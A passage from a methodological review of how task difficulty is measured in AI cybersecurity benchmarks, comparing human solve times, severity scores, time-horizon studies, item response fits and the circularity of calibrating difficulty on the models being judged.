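Competition organisers assign points to each challenge, and some benchmarks use these points as difficulty levels. Zhang and colleagues call these ratings subjective, because organisers set them before any competitor has tried the task. Ratings from different competitions are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues judge that Cell, a challenge with the highest difficulty rating in the NYU dataset, is about as hard as a Cybench task that took the first team 45 minutes, and about half of Cybench's tasks took longer than that. Some competitions lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it, so the final points reflect the human solve rate instead of the organisers' expectations.

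Severity scores, such as those from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), are available for many public vulnerabilities and help companies decide what to repair first. They run from 0 to 10 and rise with both the harm an attacker could do and the ease of the attack. A flaw that lets any visitor download a customer database with one request is severe and simple to exploit, so treating severity as difficulty would wrongly rate it as hard.

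Patch size, usually the number of changed lines, is easy to count for any bug with a public fix. It gives some indication of how much work the fix took to write, but little indication of how hard the flaw was to find. A one-line check can fix many memory errors, but finding where to put it may take days. A large patch may repeat the same change in thirty files.

For tasks that require a crash, evaluators can estimate difficulty from the length of the input that triggers the crash. Long inputs often have to satisfy more of a file format's rules before the program reaches the faulty code. But a long input can still be easy to produce if an agent can make it by starting from a valid image of several megabytes and changing four bytes, while a 20-byte input may require an exact calculation.

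The number of years a bug went unnoticed depends on how many people and tools examined the code. An obvious mistake in code for a rarely used file format can outlast a subtle one in a popular browser by years.

These four measures describe a bug, but the same bug can produce tasks of different difficulty. Severity, patch size, input length and age are identical at all four of *CyberGym*'s levels of help, even though the task is easier when the agent sees the fix. The measures could still be useful for comparing tasks of the same type and level of help. Anyone with a results table can test this by correlating the measures with the fitted difficulties. With 250 tasks, as in CWE-bench, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.06, so even a modest relation would be detectable.

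### Time horizons in offensive security

The best-known use of human time in AI evaluation is METR's *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The method fits a curve to each system's results:

log-odds of passing = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right side equals zero. The formula resembles an item response model, but log human time replaces fitted difficulty. Any two tasks of the same length therefore count as equally hard, even if systems solve one more often than the other.

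Sean Peters applied the method to offensive security in July 2025, testing nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Peters found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every five months and had reached six minutes, roughly a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks at the time. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributes this mainly to chance, because each model attempted each task only once.

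The human times are the weakest part of *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025). Only the 40 Cybench tasks had recorded times. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the rest, mostly with the help of a language model, and used Cybench tasks as reference points for the other capture-the-flag challenges. If first-solve times understate expert labour, the estimates based on them probably do too. That would lower the horizon and could explain much of the gap with METR. Peters adds that all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, which represent only a narrow part of real offensive work.

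Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, 30 times the horizon Peters found for models released about eight months earlier. At the reported doubling rate, that increase would take about 28 months, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, the human times and the token budgets.

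AISI's own cyber horizons depend on similar choices. AISI limits each system to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which it says lowers success rates but keeps the horizons measurable and comparable. Its estimates of long horizons rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a few that are unusually easy or hard for their length could change the result considerably.

### How BRIDGE turns difficulty into human time

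Liu and colleagues reverse the time-horizon method. Their four-step method, BRIDGE, estimates task difficulty from model results, then uses it to predict how long the tasks would take people.

1. The researchers record a pass or a fail for each available pair of model and task. The tasks come from METR's set of 170 timed tasks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, a machine learning benchmark and a benchmark of professional work. Where METR ran a model several times on a task, the pair counts as a pass if at least half the runs succeeded.
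2. They fit one two-parameter model to the whole table, so every task receives a difficulty b on the same scale.
3. Using only METR's tasks, they fit a straight line, log h = slope × b + intercept, where h is the human time in minutes.
4. For a task without a human time, they insert its b into this equation and read off a predicted time.

The line fits METR's tasks well, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variation in log human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of b multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a 30-minute task should take about two and a half hours (30 × 2.26² minutes).

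Liu and colleagues justify a straight line by pointing to two trends. Earlier research suggests that model ability θ rises steadily with release date, and METR found that the logarithm of the time horizon does too. If both grow linearly over time, each is a linear function of the other, and b is on the same scale as θ. But this argument concerns averages over many tasks. Individual tasks could lie far from the line, so how well they fit it has to be measured from the data.

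Liu and colleagues then tested the line on Cybench by comparing its predicted times with first-solve times. They report an R² of 0.45, with predictions for 92.3% of tasks falling between half and double the first-solve time. When they used pass rates instead of fitted difficulties, the same procedure substantially underestimated the times. Most of the models that ran Cybench were much stronger than the older ones in METR's data, and pass rates don't adjust for that difference.

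### How strong the Cybench result is

BRIDGE's Cybench comparison includes only tasks that at least one model solved. Liu and colleagues excluded the rest because their estimated difficulties are unreliable.

With at most 40 tasks, the published 92.3% can only mean that 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39 tasks were within the band. The first is the most likely, because the *Messier* corpus has BRIDGE results for only 15 Cybench tasks. In that case, the comparison leaves out two-thirds of the benchmark, and the 95% interval for the share of tasks within the band runs from about 64% to almost 100%.

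The two published statistics also suggest that the remaining tasks cover a narrow range. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, having 92.3% of them within a factor of two implies a standard deviation of about 0.57 doublings. With an R² of 0.45, the errors have 55% of the variance of the recorded times, so those times have a standard deviation of about 0.76 doublings, compared with about 2.1 for Cybench as a whole. Most of the recorded times in the comparison would then lie within a range of about 8 to 1, while the full benchmark spans 747 to 1. The true range could be wider if one prediction was extremely wrong, because that would raise the variance of the errors without pushing any other error beyond a factor of two.

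It is easier to predict times within a factor of two when the recorded times are so similar. If we predicted the same time for every task, equal to the geometric mean of the recorded times, about 81% of the predictions would be within a factor of two. For 13 tasks, that is between 10 and 11, compared with BRIDGE's 12. Unlike this constant guess, BRIDGE has to predict the overall level without using any Cybench times. The result is therefore stronger evidence that BRIDGE gets the overall level right than that it can distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones. The R² of 0.45 is more direct evidence of that ability, and it might be higher over a wider range of tasks.

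Excluding unsolved tasks hides two kinds of possible error. First, when every model fails a task like Robust CBC, which took the first team 24 hours and 54 minutes, we can't tell from the results whether it would take a person five hours or fifty. Second, some tasks are quick for people but unsolved by any model, such as Urgent in Zhang and colleagues' results. BRIDGE would assign Urgent a high difficulty and predict a time far above the 4 minutes it took people, which would be one of the largest errors the method could make.

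BRIDGE leaves out unsolved tasks, while Peters counted them as failures, which shortens the horizon. This difference might also help explain a conflict between the two studies. If security horizons were a tenth of software horizons, a model that fails half of the hour-long software tasks would also fail half of the security tasks that take the first team 6 minutes. BRIDGE sets its scale with software tasks, so it would then predict about an hour for those 6-minute security tasks. Instead, its Cybench predictions were mostly within a factor of two. The studies also used different models and limits, so the exclusion may be only part of the explanation.

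Cybench is also only weakly connected to METR's tasks. Nine models ran the Cybench tasks, and only GPT-4o also had results on METR's. SWE-bench and other benchmarks connect the other eight to METR's scale. With nine single attempts and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of a Cybench difficulty is at least 0.67, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in human time. Higher discrimination would reduce the error. Each attempt had a limit of 15 steps, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have refused requests. Refusals would raise a task's predicted human time without changing how long a person needs.

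A larger study found a much weaker relation between difficulty and human time. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* repeats BRIDGE's calibration on 1,676 tasks that have human times, using Rasch difficulties from its own pool of agents. When the researchers fitted the line on some tasks and tested it on others, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.42. On benchmarks left out of the fit, it averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between benchmarks. BRIDGE's R² of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, but it was calculated on the same METR tasks used to fit the line. Those tasks also range from single computer operations to research projects, and a correlation is usually higher over such a wide range than among tasks of similar length.

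### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

A straight line also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model simultaneously estimates each task's difficulty and a curve relating difficulty to log human time. The curve can bend but cannot slope downwards.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve relating difficulty to task length was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, half-hour tasks were therefore only slightly harder for the AI systems than two-minute ones. A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. When Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of related tasks and predicted the results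 on them, the curved model scored better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

This makes it hard to predict human time from difficulty. On BRIDGE's line, a 30-minute task is 3.3 units of b harder than a 2-minute task. If the real gap is close to zero, a task with a fitted difficulty in that region could take a person almost any time from 2 to 30 minutes. Cybench's 11 short tasks, with first-solve times of 2 to 11 minutes, show a similar lack of order. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because a 10-minute first-solve time could correspond to an hour or more of ordinary expert work.

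Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for anyone who expresses ability in external units such as human time. For METR's tasks, they assume the answers to the first three are favourable and use their curve to investigate the other two. Applying these questions to security reveals several weaknesses.

- *Do the tasks represent real work?* Capture-the-flag challenges cover only part of what attackers do, and defenders have different jobs altogether.
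- *Are one ability per agent and one difficulty per task enough?* The agreement between repeated attempts in CWE-bench suggests that agents also have strengths and gaps on particular tasks.
- *Does the external measure have a clear meaning that stays the same across tasks, and did someone measure it well?* Cybench's times fall short here, since their starting points and the numbers of competing teams differ between competitions.
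- *Does the measure predict difficulty?* The evidence from Cybench is good for separating very short tasks from long ones and poor within the short ones.
- *Does an equal difference in the measure mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?* On METR's tasks it does not, and answering the question for security would take a benchmark with many timed tasks at every length.

The fitted scale can still be useful when it is only weakly related to human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to minutes, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own curved model did. They suggest that METR's straight-line method may in effect have been measuring ability on the item response scale. If so, the ranking of systems would be sound even where the conversion to minutes is doubtful.

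### Predicting difficulty from the task text

An evaluator can also train a program to predict fitted difficulty from the task's description, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each task and writes out its reasoning. The method then measures how uncertain five smaller language models are about each next word of that reasoning. A regression predicts difficulty from these uncertainties and other features, such as the structure of the task text and an embedding of the reasoning (a list of numbers that represents its meaning).

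The researchers tested the predictions on new tasks from benchmarks used to fit the regression and on benchmarks that were not used to fit it. The table gives rank correlations with fitted difficulty within each benchmark.

| Features | New tasks from known benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| One model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
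| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined features clearly contain some information about difficulty, since text length alone predicts very little. But the relevant result for someone designing a new security benchmark is the one for unseen benchmarks, and at 0.225 it is low. In a separate comparison, ordinary linear regression raised it to 0.295 and ordered 60% of task pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Performance also varied widely between benchmarks, only one of which covers security.

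The main advantage of predicting difficulty is that it uses fewer tokens. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, the researchers assume that ten attempts per task at 100,000 tokens each would use 100 million tokens, while their predictions need about 4 million, or 25 times fewer. But the ten attempts provide much more information. A correlation of 0.4 means that the predictions account for about 16% of the variation in difficulty. If difficulties have a standard deviation of about 2.25 logits, as in the rough calculation for CWE-bench, even a single attempt per task by an agent of average ability would account for about 40%.

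With runs of 100,000 tokens, one attempt per task therefore uses two and a half times as many tokens as the prediction and gives about two and a half times as much information. Prediction has a clearer advantage when runs are long, because an attempt that used AISI's full limit of 2.5 million tokens would use more than 60 times as many as predicting the task's difficulty. Designers could use the predictions to choose which of several hundred draft tasks to try first, then base the difficulties they publish on real attempts.

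### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Main cost | When it is available | Does it depend on AI results? | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-solve time | Searching competition records | After a human competition | No | The fastest team needed a long time |
| Expert working time | Several experts per task | Before any agent runs | No | A skilled person needs a long time |
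| Organisers' points | Almost none | Usually before the competition | No | The organisers expected a hard challenge |
| Severity, patch size, input length or age | Almost none | Once someone has documented the bug | No | The bug is serious, extensive, awkward to trigger or old |
| Prediction from text | About 40,000 tokens per task | Once someone has written the task | Yes, through its training data | The task resembles ones that agents failed |
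| Fitted difficulty | Many runs by many agents | After the runs | Yes | Capable agents tend to fail |

Expert working time has the clearest practical meaning. A company can compare it with a salary, and a risk analyst can use it to estimate how much labour an AI system would save an attacker. It is also by far the most expensive measure. If four experts each spent an average of two hours on each of 250 tasks, they would work 2,000 hours, which would cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. Running all of *SecProbe*'s agents once costs about $5,000. A compromise is to time experts on a sample of 30 or 40 tasks spanning the full range of difficulty, which is enough to show whether the relation with fitted difficulty is strong and roughly linear.

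First-solve time is the best choice when the budget is small and the tasks come from a competition with good records. It reflects human performance and doesn't depend on AI results, so it is a useful check on whether the difficulty scale is based on the same models it is used to judge. Comparisons are safest between tasks from the same competition with very different times. Organisers' points and features of the bug are best kept for rough initial sorting, such as checking that a benchmark includes more than one kind of task.

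Fitted difficulty is the most relevant measure for predicting which tasks an agent will pass. It includes obstacles that may not affect how long people take, such as a picture that people read at a glance but a text-only agent can't see. But it is unavailable for a new task, and model results set no upper bound on it for an unsolved task, so it is least informative about the tasks that matter most for future models.

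An evaluator can combine the two kinds of measure by using a proxy to set the prior for each task's difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian's model does with human time. The three agents in the hand-worked example have abilities of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3. If all three fail a task in all four attempts, its most probable difficulty is about 3.0 when human time predicts 2, and about 2.1 when it predicts 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. For a task with 5 passes in the 12 attempts, a prediction of 2 moves the estimate only from 0.84 without the prior to 1.16, because the results carry more weight.

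The standard deviation of such a prior should come from tasks where both the proxy and the fitted difficulty are known. If the proxy is weak, the prior will be wide and will hardly affect the estimates for tasks with mixed results. An evaluator who uses a proxy should also keep difficulties fitted without it. Otherwise, any later test of whether human time predicts difficulty will partly compare human time with itself.

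## When the same models set the difficulty and are judged by it

An item response model estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the same table of results. When a Rasch model is fitted to a complete table, a task gets a high difficulty (b) because the agents rarely passed it. If an analyst says that a new agent "solves hard tasks", meaning tasks with a high b, the claim may therefore mean only that the agent passed tasks that other agents usually failed.

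*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimating difficulty from the same models being judged is circular when the goal is to learn how capability relates to difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) objects more broadly that any benchmark calibrated on people or current AI systems becomes circular or soon saturates. How much this circularity matters depends on what the analyst wants to conclude.

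### Gains that disappear into the difficulties

Suppose security experts have marked some of a benchmark's tasks as hard, and every agent in the pool then improves by δ logits on those tasks and no others. An agent's log-odds of passing one of them become

θ + δ − b = θ − (b − δ)

The left side describes better agents and the right side describes easier tasks. Both give the same predictions, so an analyst can't distinguish them using any results table. With average ability fixed at zero, the fit lowers the difficulty of every marked task by δ and leaves the abilities unchanged. To the analyst, progress on hard tasks then looks as if the tasks were easier than the experts thought.

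The gain shows up only if the table also includes agents without it, and even then only as a difference between agents. If some agents pass a task more often than predicted, the others must fall short by the same total, because the fit makes the expected number of passes on each task equal the observed number. When the fit also estimates abilities, each agent's results balance across tasks in the same way, so an agent that beats the prediction on hard tasks must fall below it on easier ones.

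Using results to pick out the hard tasks causes a further problem, because some tasks look hard only through bad luck. Suppose ten equally able agents each attempt many tasks once, with a 50% chance of passing each task. On about 17% of the tasks, three or fewer agents will pass. If the analyst labels these tasks hard, the ten agents' pass rate on them is only 26%. A new agent of the same ability would pass about 50% of them, which would look like a large improvement.

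Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, and a hierarchical prior reduces it further by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. With four attempts per agent, the analyst can also use two attempts to choose the hard tasks and the other two to measure performance on them. This removes the bias caused by luck in individual runs, but the chosen tasks will still tend to be ones that the original agents are unusually bad at.

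### Which conclusions are safe

Estimating difficulty from the same agents being judged does little harm when the conclusion is about the agents and tasks in the table. Placing them on one scale lets an evaluator compare agents that ran different tasks, or predict how an agent would do on a task it skipped. These predictions can be wrong, but an evaluator can test them by leaving some known outcomes out of the fit and checking the predictions against them.

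Using the estimated difficulties to choose informative tasks is also safe. In the Rasch model, how informative a task is depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability θ and the task's difficulty b. If the difficulties are somewhat wrong, the evaluator will choose less informative tasks and need more tasks overall.

Claims about anything outside the table need more care. For example, if a proxy based on language models' uncertainty correlates with fitted difficulty, it may help predict which tasks agents fail. But language models produced both numbers, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that the proxy captures how hard the tasks are for people.

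Liu and colleagues' forecasts have a related problem. They take the best model from each two-month release window, convert its fitted ability into human working time, and find that the length of task these models can solve doubles about every six months. They describe this as independent validation of METR's trend, which had a doubling time of about seven months. But the conversion is based on METR's human times, and the ability estimates are based partly on METR's results. The results from other benchmarks add new evidence, but some of the agreement comes from reusing METR's data.

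A capability threshold can also fail because ability is measured relative to the other agents in the pool. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any agent whose ability exceeds 2 logits, on a scale where the pool's average is zero. If the company refits the scale each year with current agents, and they all improve by the same amount, no agent ever crosses the threshold. A rule such as "passes at least half of these 30 named tasks in a single attempt" avoids this, because the result doesn't depend on other agents.

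Fitted difficulty is also a poor guide to what would stop a human attacker. Every model failed Cybench's Urgent task, but people solved it in 4 minutes. An analyst who concluded from the models' failures that the task was hard for everyone would overestimate how hard a similar weakness would be for people to exploit.

### How much one agent moves a difficulty

An agent's influence on the difficulties used to judge it can be calculated for each task. With all the agents included, the observed and expected numbers of passes are equal. Removing agent *m* lowers the observed total by its passes, c, and the expected total by np, where n is its number of attempts and p its predicted chance of passing. If the agent did better than predicted, the expected total for the remaining agents is now c − np higher than the observed total, so the difficulty has to rise to make them equal again.

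Dividing that surplus by the remaining agents' information gives the approximate correction, just as in the hand-worked fit:

change in b ≈ (c − np) / Σ n′p′(1 − p′), summed over the remaining agents

In the hand-worked task, the strongest agent passed three of its four attempts, 0.64 more than the expected 2.36. The other two agents provide 1.71 units of information, so removing the strongest agent should raise the difficulty b by about 0.64 / 1.71 = 0.37. Solving the full equation again with abilities held fixed raises b by 0.40, from 0.84 to 1.24. The table shows the results of leaving out each agent in turn.

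| Ability of the agent removed | Passes in 4 attempts | Expected passes | Approximate change in b | Exact new b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 2.36 | +0.37 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | +0.20 | 1.03 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.50 | 0.32 |

The weakest agent has the largest effect because its four failures were further from the prediction than either of the other results.

An agent's influence on the difficulty estimate also makes its own results look less surprising. When the estimate includes the strongest agent, that agent's predicted chance of passing the task is 59%, so its three passes are 0.64 more than expected. Without it, the predicted chance is 49%, and the same three passes are 1.04 more than expected. Including the agent therefore reduces the excess by 38%.

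The hidden share is roughly the agent's share of the information about the task, which is 36% here. In a pool of eleven equally informative agents, it would be about 9%. The shares are less equal on very hard tasks, because agents with almost no chance of passing provide little information. For a task of difficulty 3.0, the strongest of the three agents provides 54% of the information. The circularity is therefore worst when an analyst uses the hardest tasks to judge the strongest agent, which is also where claims of new capabilities usually arise.

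### Leaving out the judged agent

An obvious remedy is to refit the task difficulties without the agent being evaluated, then use them to estimate its ability or predict its results. The refit must keep the scale's zero point fixed.

Sun and colleagues tested how much their difficulty estimates depend on any single model, using their benchmarks that don't involve agents. They fitted the difficulties with 12 models, then refitted them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest correlation in any single refit was 0.91. They conclude that 12 models are enough for stable estimates.

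The correlations were likely to be high because each pair of fits shared 11 of its 12 models. Each model also answered every question at least four times, more than in many security tables. A correlation across a whole benchmark can stay high even if b changes a lot for a few of the hardest tasks, where one strong agent has the most influence. For a security benchmark, it would be more useful to report the change in b for each task the judged agent passed.

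Leaving out one agent also does little if closely related agents remain. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size, or about 20 models per combination. Removing one model barely changes the difficulties, and the related models that remain may fail the same questions for the same reasons. An analyst who wants an independent standard should remove the whole family, along with every other scaffold that ran the same model.

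When only the judged agent has solved a task, removing that agent's results leaves just a lower bound on the task's difficulty. The analyst can still report that the agent solved a task all the others failed, but not how many logits of progress this represents.

### Freezing difficulties from earlier models

An evaluator can also estimate the difficulties once and keep them fixed when scoring new agents. A new agent then doesn't affect the scale used to judge it, and its score doesn't change when competitors improve.

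*SecProbe* tests this approach. It used six of its nine models to build and calibrate the tasks and held out the other three. Each model ran in both scaffolds, and both versions stayed on the same side of the split, so there were six held-out agents. *SecProbe* then fixed the pool of 353 tasks and their estimated difficulties and discriminations, so the held-out agents' results could change only their own ability estimates.

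The test compared three ways of choosing which tasks a held-out agent should attempt. Adaptive selection uses the agent's results so far to pick the task expected to give the most information about it. The other two methods were random choice and a fixed order, set before any results came in, that ranked tasks from most to least expected information. All three methods started from the same 20 tasks, and the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 different starting sets.

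| Result | Adaptive selection | Random choice | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed to reach an ability error of 0.15 | 140 | 181 | 194 |
| Ability error after 100 tasks | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Ability error after 200 tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.145 |

Adaptive selection reached the target with 23% fewer tasks than random choice. That is good evidence that frozen difficulties can help choose tasks for models outside the calibration pool.

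These errors were measured against the ability estimated from all 353 tasks in the same pool, using the same frozen parameters. If every difficulty were half a logit too low for the held-out models, the short and full tests would both underestimate their abilities by half a logit, and the reported error would not change. The short test is also part of the full one, so the error falls to zero once an agent has attempted every task. When tasks are chosen at random, sampling arithmetic suggests that an error of 0.15 against the full pool corresponds to about 0.21 against the agent's true ability on an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

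The held-out models also came from the same period as the calibration models. Freezing is riskier when the new agents are much stronger than the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests this on question-answering benchmarks. It fits several methods to the weakest 50% or 70% of models, then uses them to estimate the full scores of the strongest 30% from their results on a tenth of the questions.

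Averaging scores on a random sample of questions worked better than every method but one, and that method's confidence intervals overlapped with those of random sampling. The methods that failed relied on patterns among the weaker models that no longer held for the strongest. These tests measure how well the methods recover total scores, so they don't show how far off the difficulty estimates for individual questions were. They do suggest that an evaluator should periodically give new agents a random sample of tasks as well as the adaptively chosen ones.

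Frozen difficulties measure how hard tasks were for the earlier models, even when they transfer well. A pass on a task with a frozen b of 3 shows only that the new agent can do something those models rarely could.

### Labels that people assigned beforehand

Meng and colleagues argue for using difficulty labels that people assigned before anyone tested a model. They wanted to know whether recent models have improved more on hard tasks than their general progress would predict. If model results determined which tasks were hard, the answer would partly depend on the models being compared.

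They first grouped METR's tasks by human working time and measured how quickly success rates rose before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. They also fitted a Rasch model with fixed task difficulties and one steadily rising ability, to see how quickly success rates would rise from general progress alone. The table shows the rise in percentage points per year for three of their six groups.

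| Human time | Before | After | After, predicted from general progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The Rasch model predicts most of the apparent shift in progress from short tasks to long ones. Success rates rise fastest on tasks that models pass about half the time, and for more able models those are longer tasks. Success rates rose clearly faster than predicted only on tasks over four hours. Newer models usually ran in newer scaffolds, so Meng and colleagues can't attribute that extra gain to the models.

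They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer without a scaffold. It has results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which carry labels of easy, medium or hard from programming contests. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only and froze it. They then fitted the results on the 350 hard problems:

log-odds of passing = α × frozen ability + c + δ × recent

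Here c is a separate constant for each problem, and "recent" is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for older ones. δ is the gain of interest, and α lets hard problems separate models more or less sharply than other problems do. Meng and colleagues fixed α in advance because the data could not reliably distinguish it from δ.

With α = 1, the estimated gain was 0.40 logits, enough to raise a pass rate of 18% to about 25%. The 95% interval was 0.16 to 0.67 when resampling problems and 0.09 to 0.60 when resampling models. The gain would disappear if α were about 1.22 or higher, although the study's own estimate of α was 0.83. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Leaving them out reduced the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, both before a small correction for bias.

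People decided which problems were hard, so the labels don't depend on model results, but the constant for each problem still does. The analysis can estimate δ only because older and newer models attempted the same hard problems. Without the older models, the constants would absorb the whole gain, as in the earlier example where every agent improved. Meng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to repeat the analysis on mathematics contests, where each contest had results from at most two older models. Those contests also had no suitable difficulty label, only the order of the problems.

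Using labels assigned beforehand therefore greatly reduces coverage. LiveCodeBench has only three levels, so its labels don't rank the 350 hard problems against each other. The result covers only short programming problems and may not hold for agents that work for hours with tools. Meng and colleagues found few public benchmarks with the data they needed, and they point out that evaluators can't make the comparison now because companies no longer offer the leading older models.

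A security version would face the same constraints. Cybench has first-solve times and results from 2024 models, but without guidance those models solved only tasks from the group with the shortest times. A newer model has plenty of room to improve on the longer tasks, but the older models' failures don't show how close they came to solving them.

### Setting the difficulty when building the task

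Evaluators who write new tasks can build different levels of difficulty into them. *SecProbe* tests this with 30 sets of three repair tasks. The tasks in each set share a type of weakness and a software specification, but one is easy, one is medium and one is hard. The harder versions have larger programs, more flaws and attack routes, or more demanding tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the 90 tasks five times in one scaffold. It passed 44.0% of attempts on the easy versions, 27.3% on the medium ones and 13.3% on the hard ones. These differences are about 0.7 logits from easy to medium and 0.9 from medium to hard. The pass rates followed the intended order in 22 of the 30 sets of three versions, compared with 5 expected from random ordering without ties. The design choices clearly affect difficulty, though the test used only one agent. The differences between levels are modest compared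 with the standard deviation of fitted difficulties in CWE-bench, which is roughly 2 to 2.5 logits.

Hernández-Orallo wants a difficulty scale that extends beyond what any current model can solve, which difficulty fitted to model results can't do. In the proposed test, models continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia". The difficulty of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest description that leads a small reference model to the right answer, plus the logarithm of the computation it needs. A description takes more bits when the reference model assigns its words lower probability. In a trial with twelve models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance, so models generally did worse on sequences with higher difficulty.

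The tested models' results don't affect these difficulties, although the scale still depends on a language model's probabilities. The idea would be harder to apply to security. The test's designer knows a sequence's rule from the start and can search for shorter ways to describe the sequence. For a real vulnerability, an evaluator may know one working exploit but not whether a much simpler one exists.

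## How the choice of models changes the estimates

If the Rasch model holds, two evaluators who test entirely different agents will get the same task difficulties, apart from random error and the arbitrary zero of the scale. In practice, the choice of agents affects the estimates in several ways, and some common stability checks are too weak to detect this.

### Why the agents should not matter

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of two tasks, with difficulties of 0.2 and 1.2, and passes exactly one of them. Under the Rasch model, the odds that it passed the easier one are

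P(passes only the easier) / P(passes only the harder) = e^(θ − 0.2) / e^(θ − 1.2) = e^1 ≈ 2.72

The ability θ cancels out, so weak and strong agents give the same answer about the gap between the tasks.

| Ability of the agent | Passes only the easier task | Passes only the harder task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.72 |
| 0 | 34.6% | 12.7% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 26.6% | 9.8% | 2.72 |

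The weakest agent passes exactly one of the tasks only about 5% of the time, so an evaluator would need about nine times as many attempts from it as from the agent of ability 0 to measure the gap equally well.

*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, defines the psychometric term *measurement invariance* as test items measuring the same thing in different groups. Without it, comparisons between the groups aren't valid. For a security benchmark, the groups might be agents from different companies or years.

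### Uneven strengths in CWE-bench

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar pass rates on CWE-bench, 67.1% and 64.2%. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. If difficulties are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 2.25 logits, the Rasch model predicts roughly 25 such tasks by chance alone, half of the 50 observed.

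Other leading agents show the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each passed between 193 and 198 tasks at least once, but they had only 159 of those tasks in common. Together they passed 226 different tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also point out that the leader changes from one class of weakness to another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead three of the ten classes, Gemini 4 Argon leads two, Muse Wonder leads one, and one is tied. This is weaker evidence than the disagreement on individual tasks, because each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. With 25 tasks and four attempts at each, an agent's pass rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points from luck alone. The four leaders' overall pass rates are within 3 points of each other, so the lead would change between classes even if the agents had identical strengths. The agents also ran in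 four different scaffolds, which may account for some of the real differences.

When agents are better at some kinds of task than others, a task's estimated difficulty depends on the mix of agents. Suppose two kinds of agent have the same overall ability of 0, but one kind passes a certain cryptography task 70% of the time and the other 30%. A pool with six of the first kind and two of the second has a pass rate of 60%, which gives a difficulty of −0.4. A pool with two of the first kind and six of the second has a pass rate of 40%, which gives a difficulty of 0.4. The estimate differs by 0.8 logits, although only the mix of agents has changed.

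A model that gives each agent several abilities could represent this, but a small pool may not have enough data to fit it. Sun and colleagues tried two abilities per model on 15 of their smaller benchmarks, and the sampling chains agreed acceptably on only one. Some of the disagreement may arise because swapping the two abilities can leave every prediction unchanged, so separate chains may label them differently.

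### Related models, training data and range

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may find the same tasks unusually easy or hard. Suppose this shared effect varies across developers and tasks with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If developers are equally represented, the effect alone gives a difficulty estimate a standard error of 0.58 with three developers and 0.30 with eleven. Adding more models from each developer does not reduce this error.

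If some developers contribute more models than others, we can calculate an effective number of developers by squaring the total number of models and dividing the result by the sum of the developers' squared model counts.

| Pool | Agents or models | Developers | Effective developers |
|---|---|---|---|
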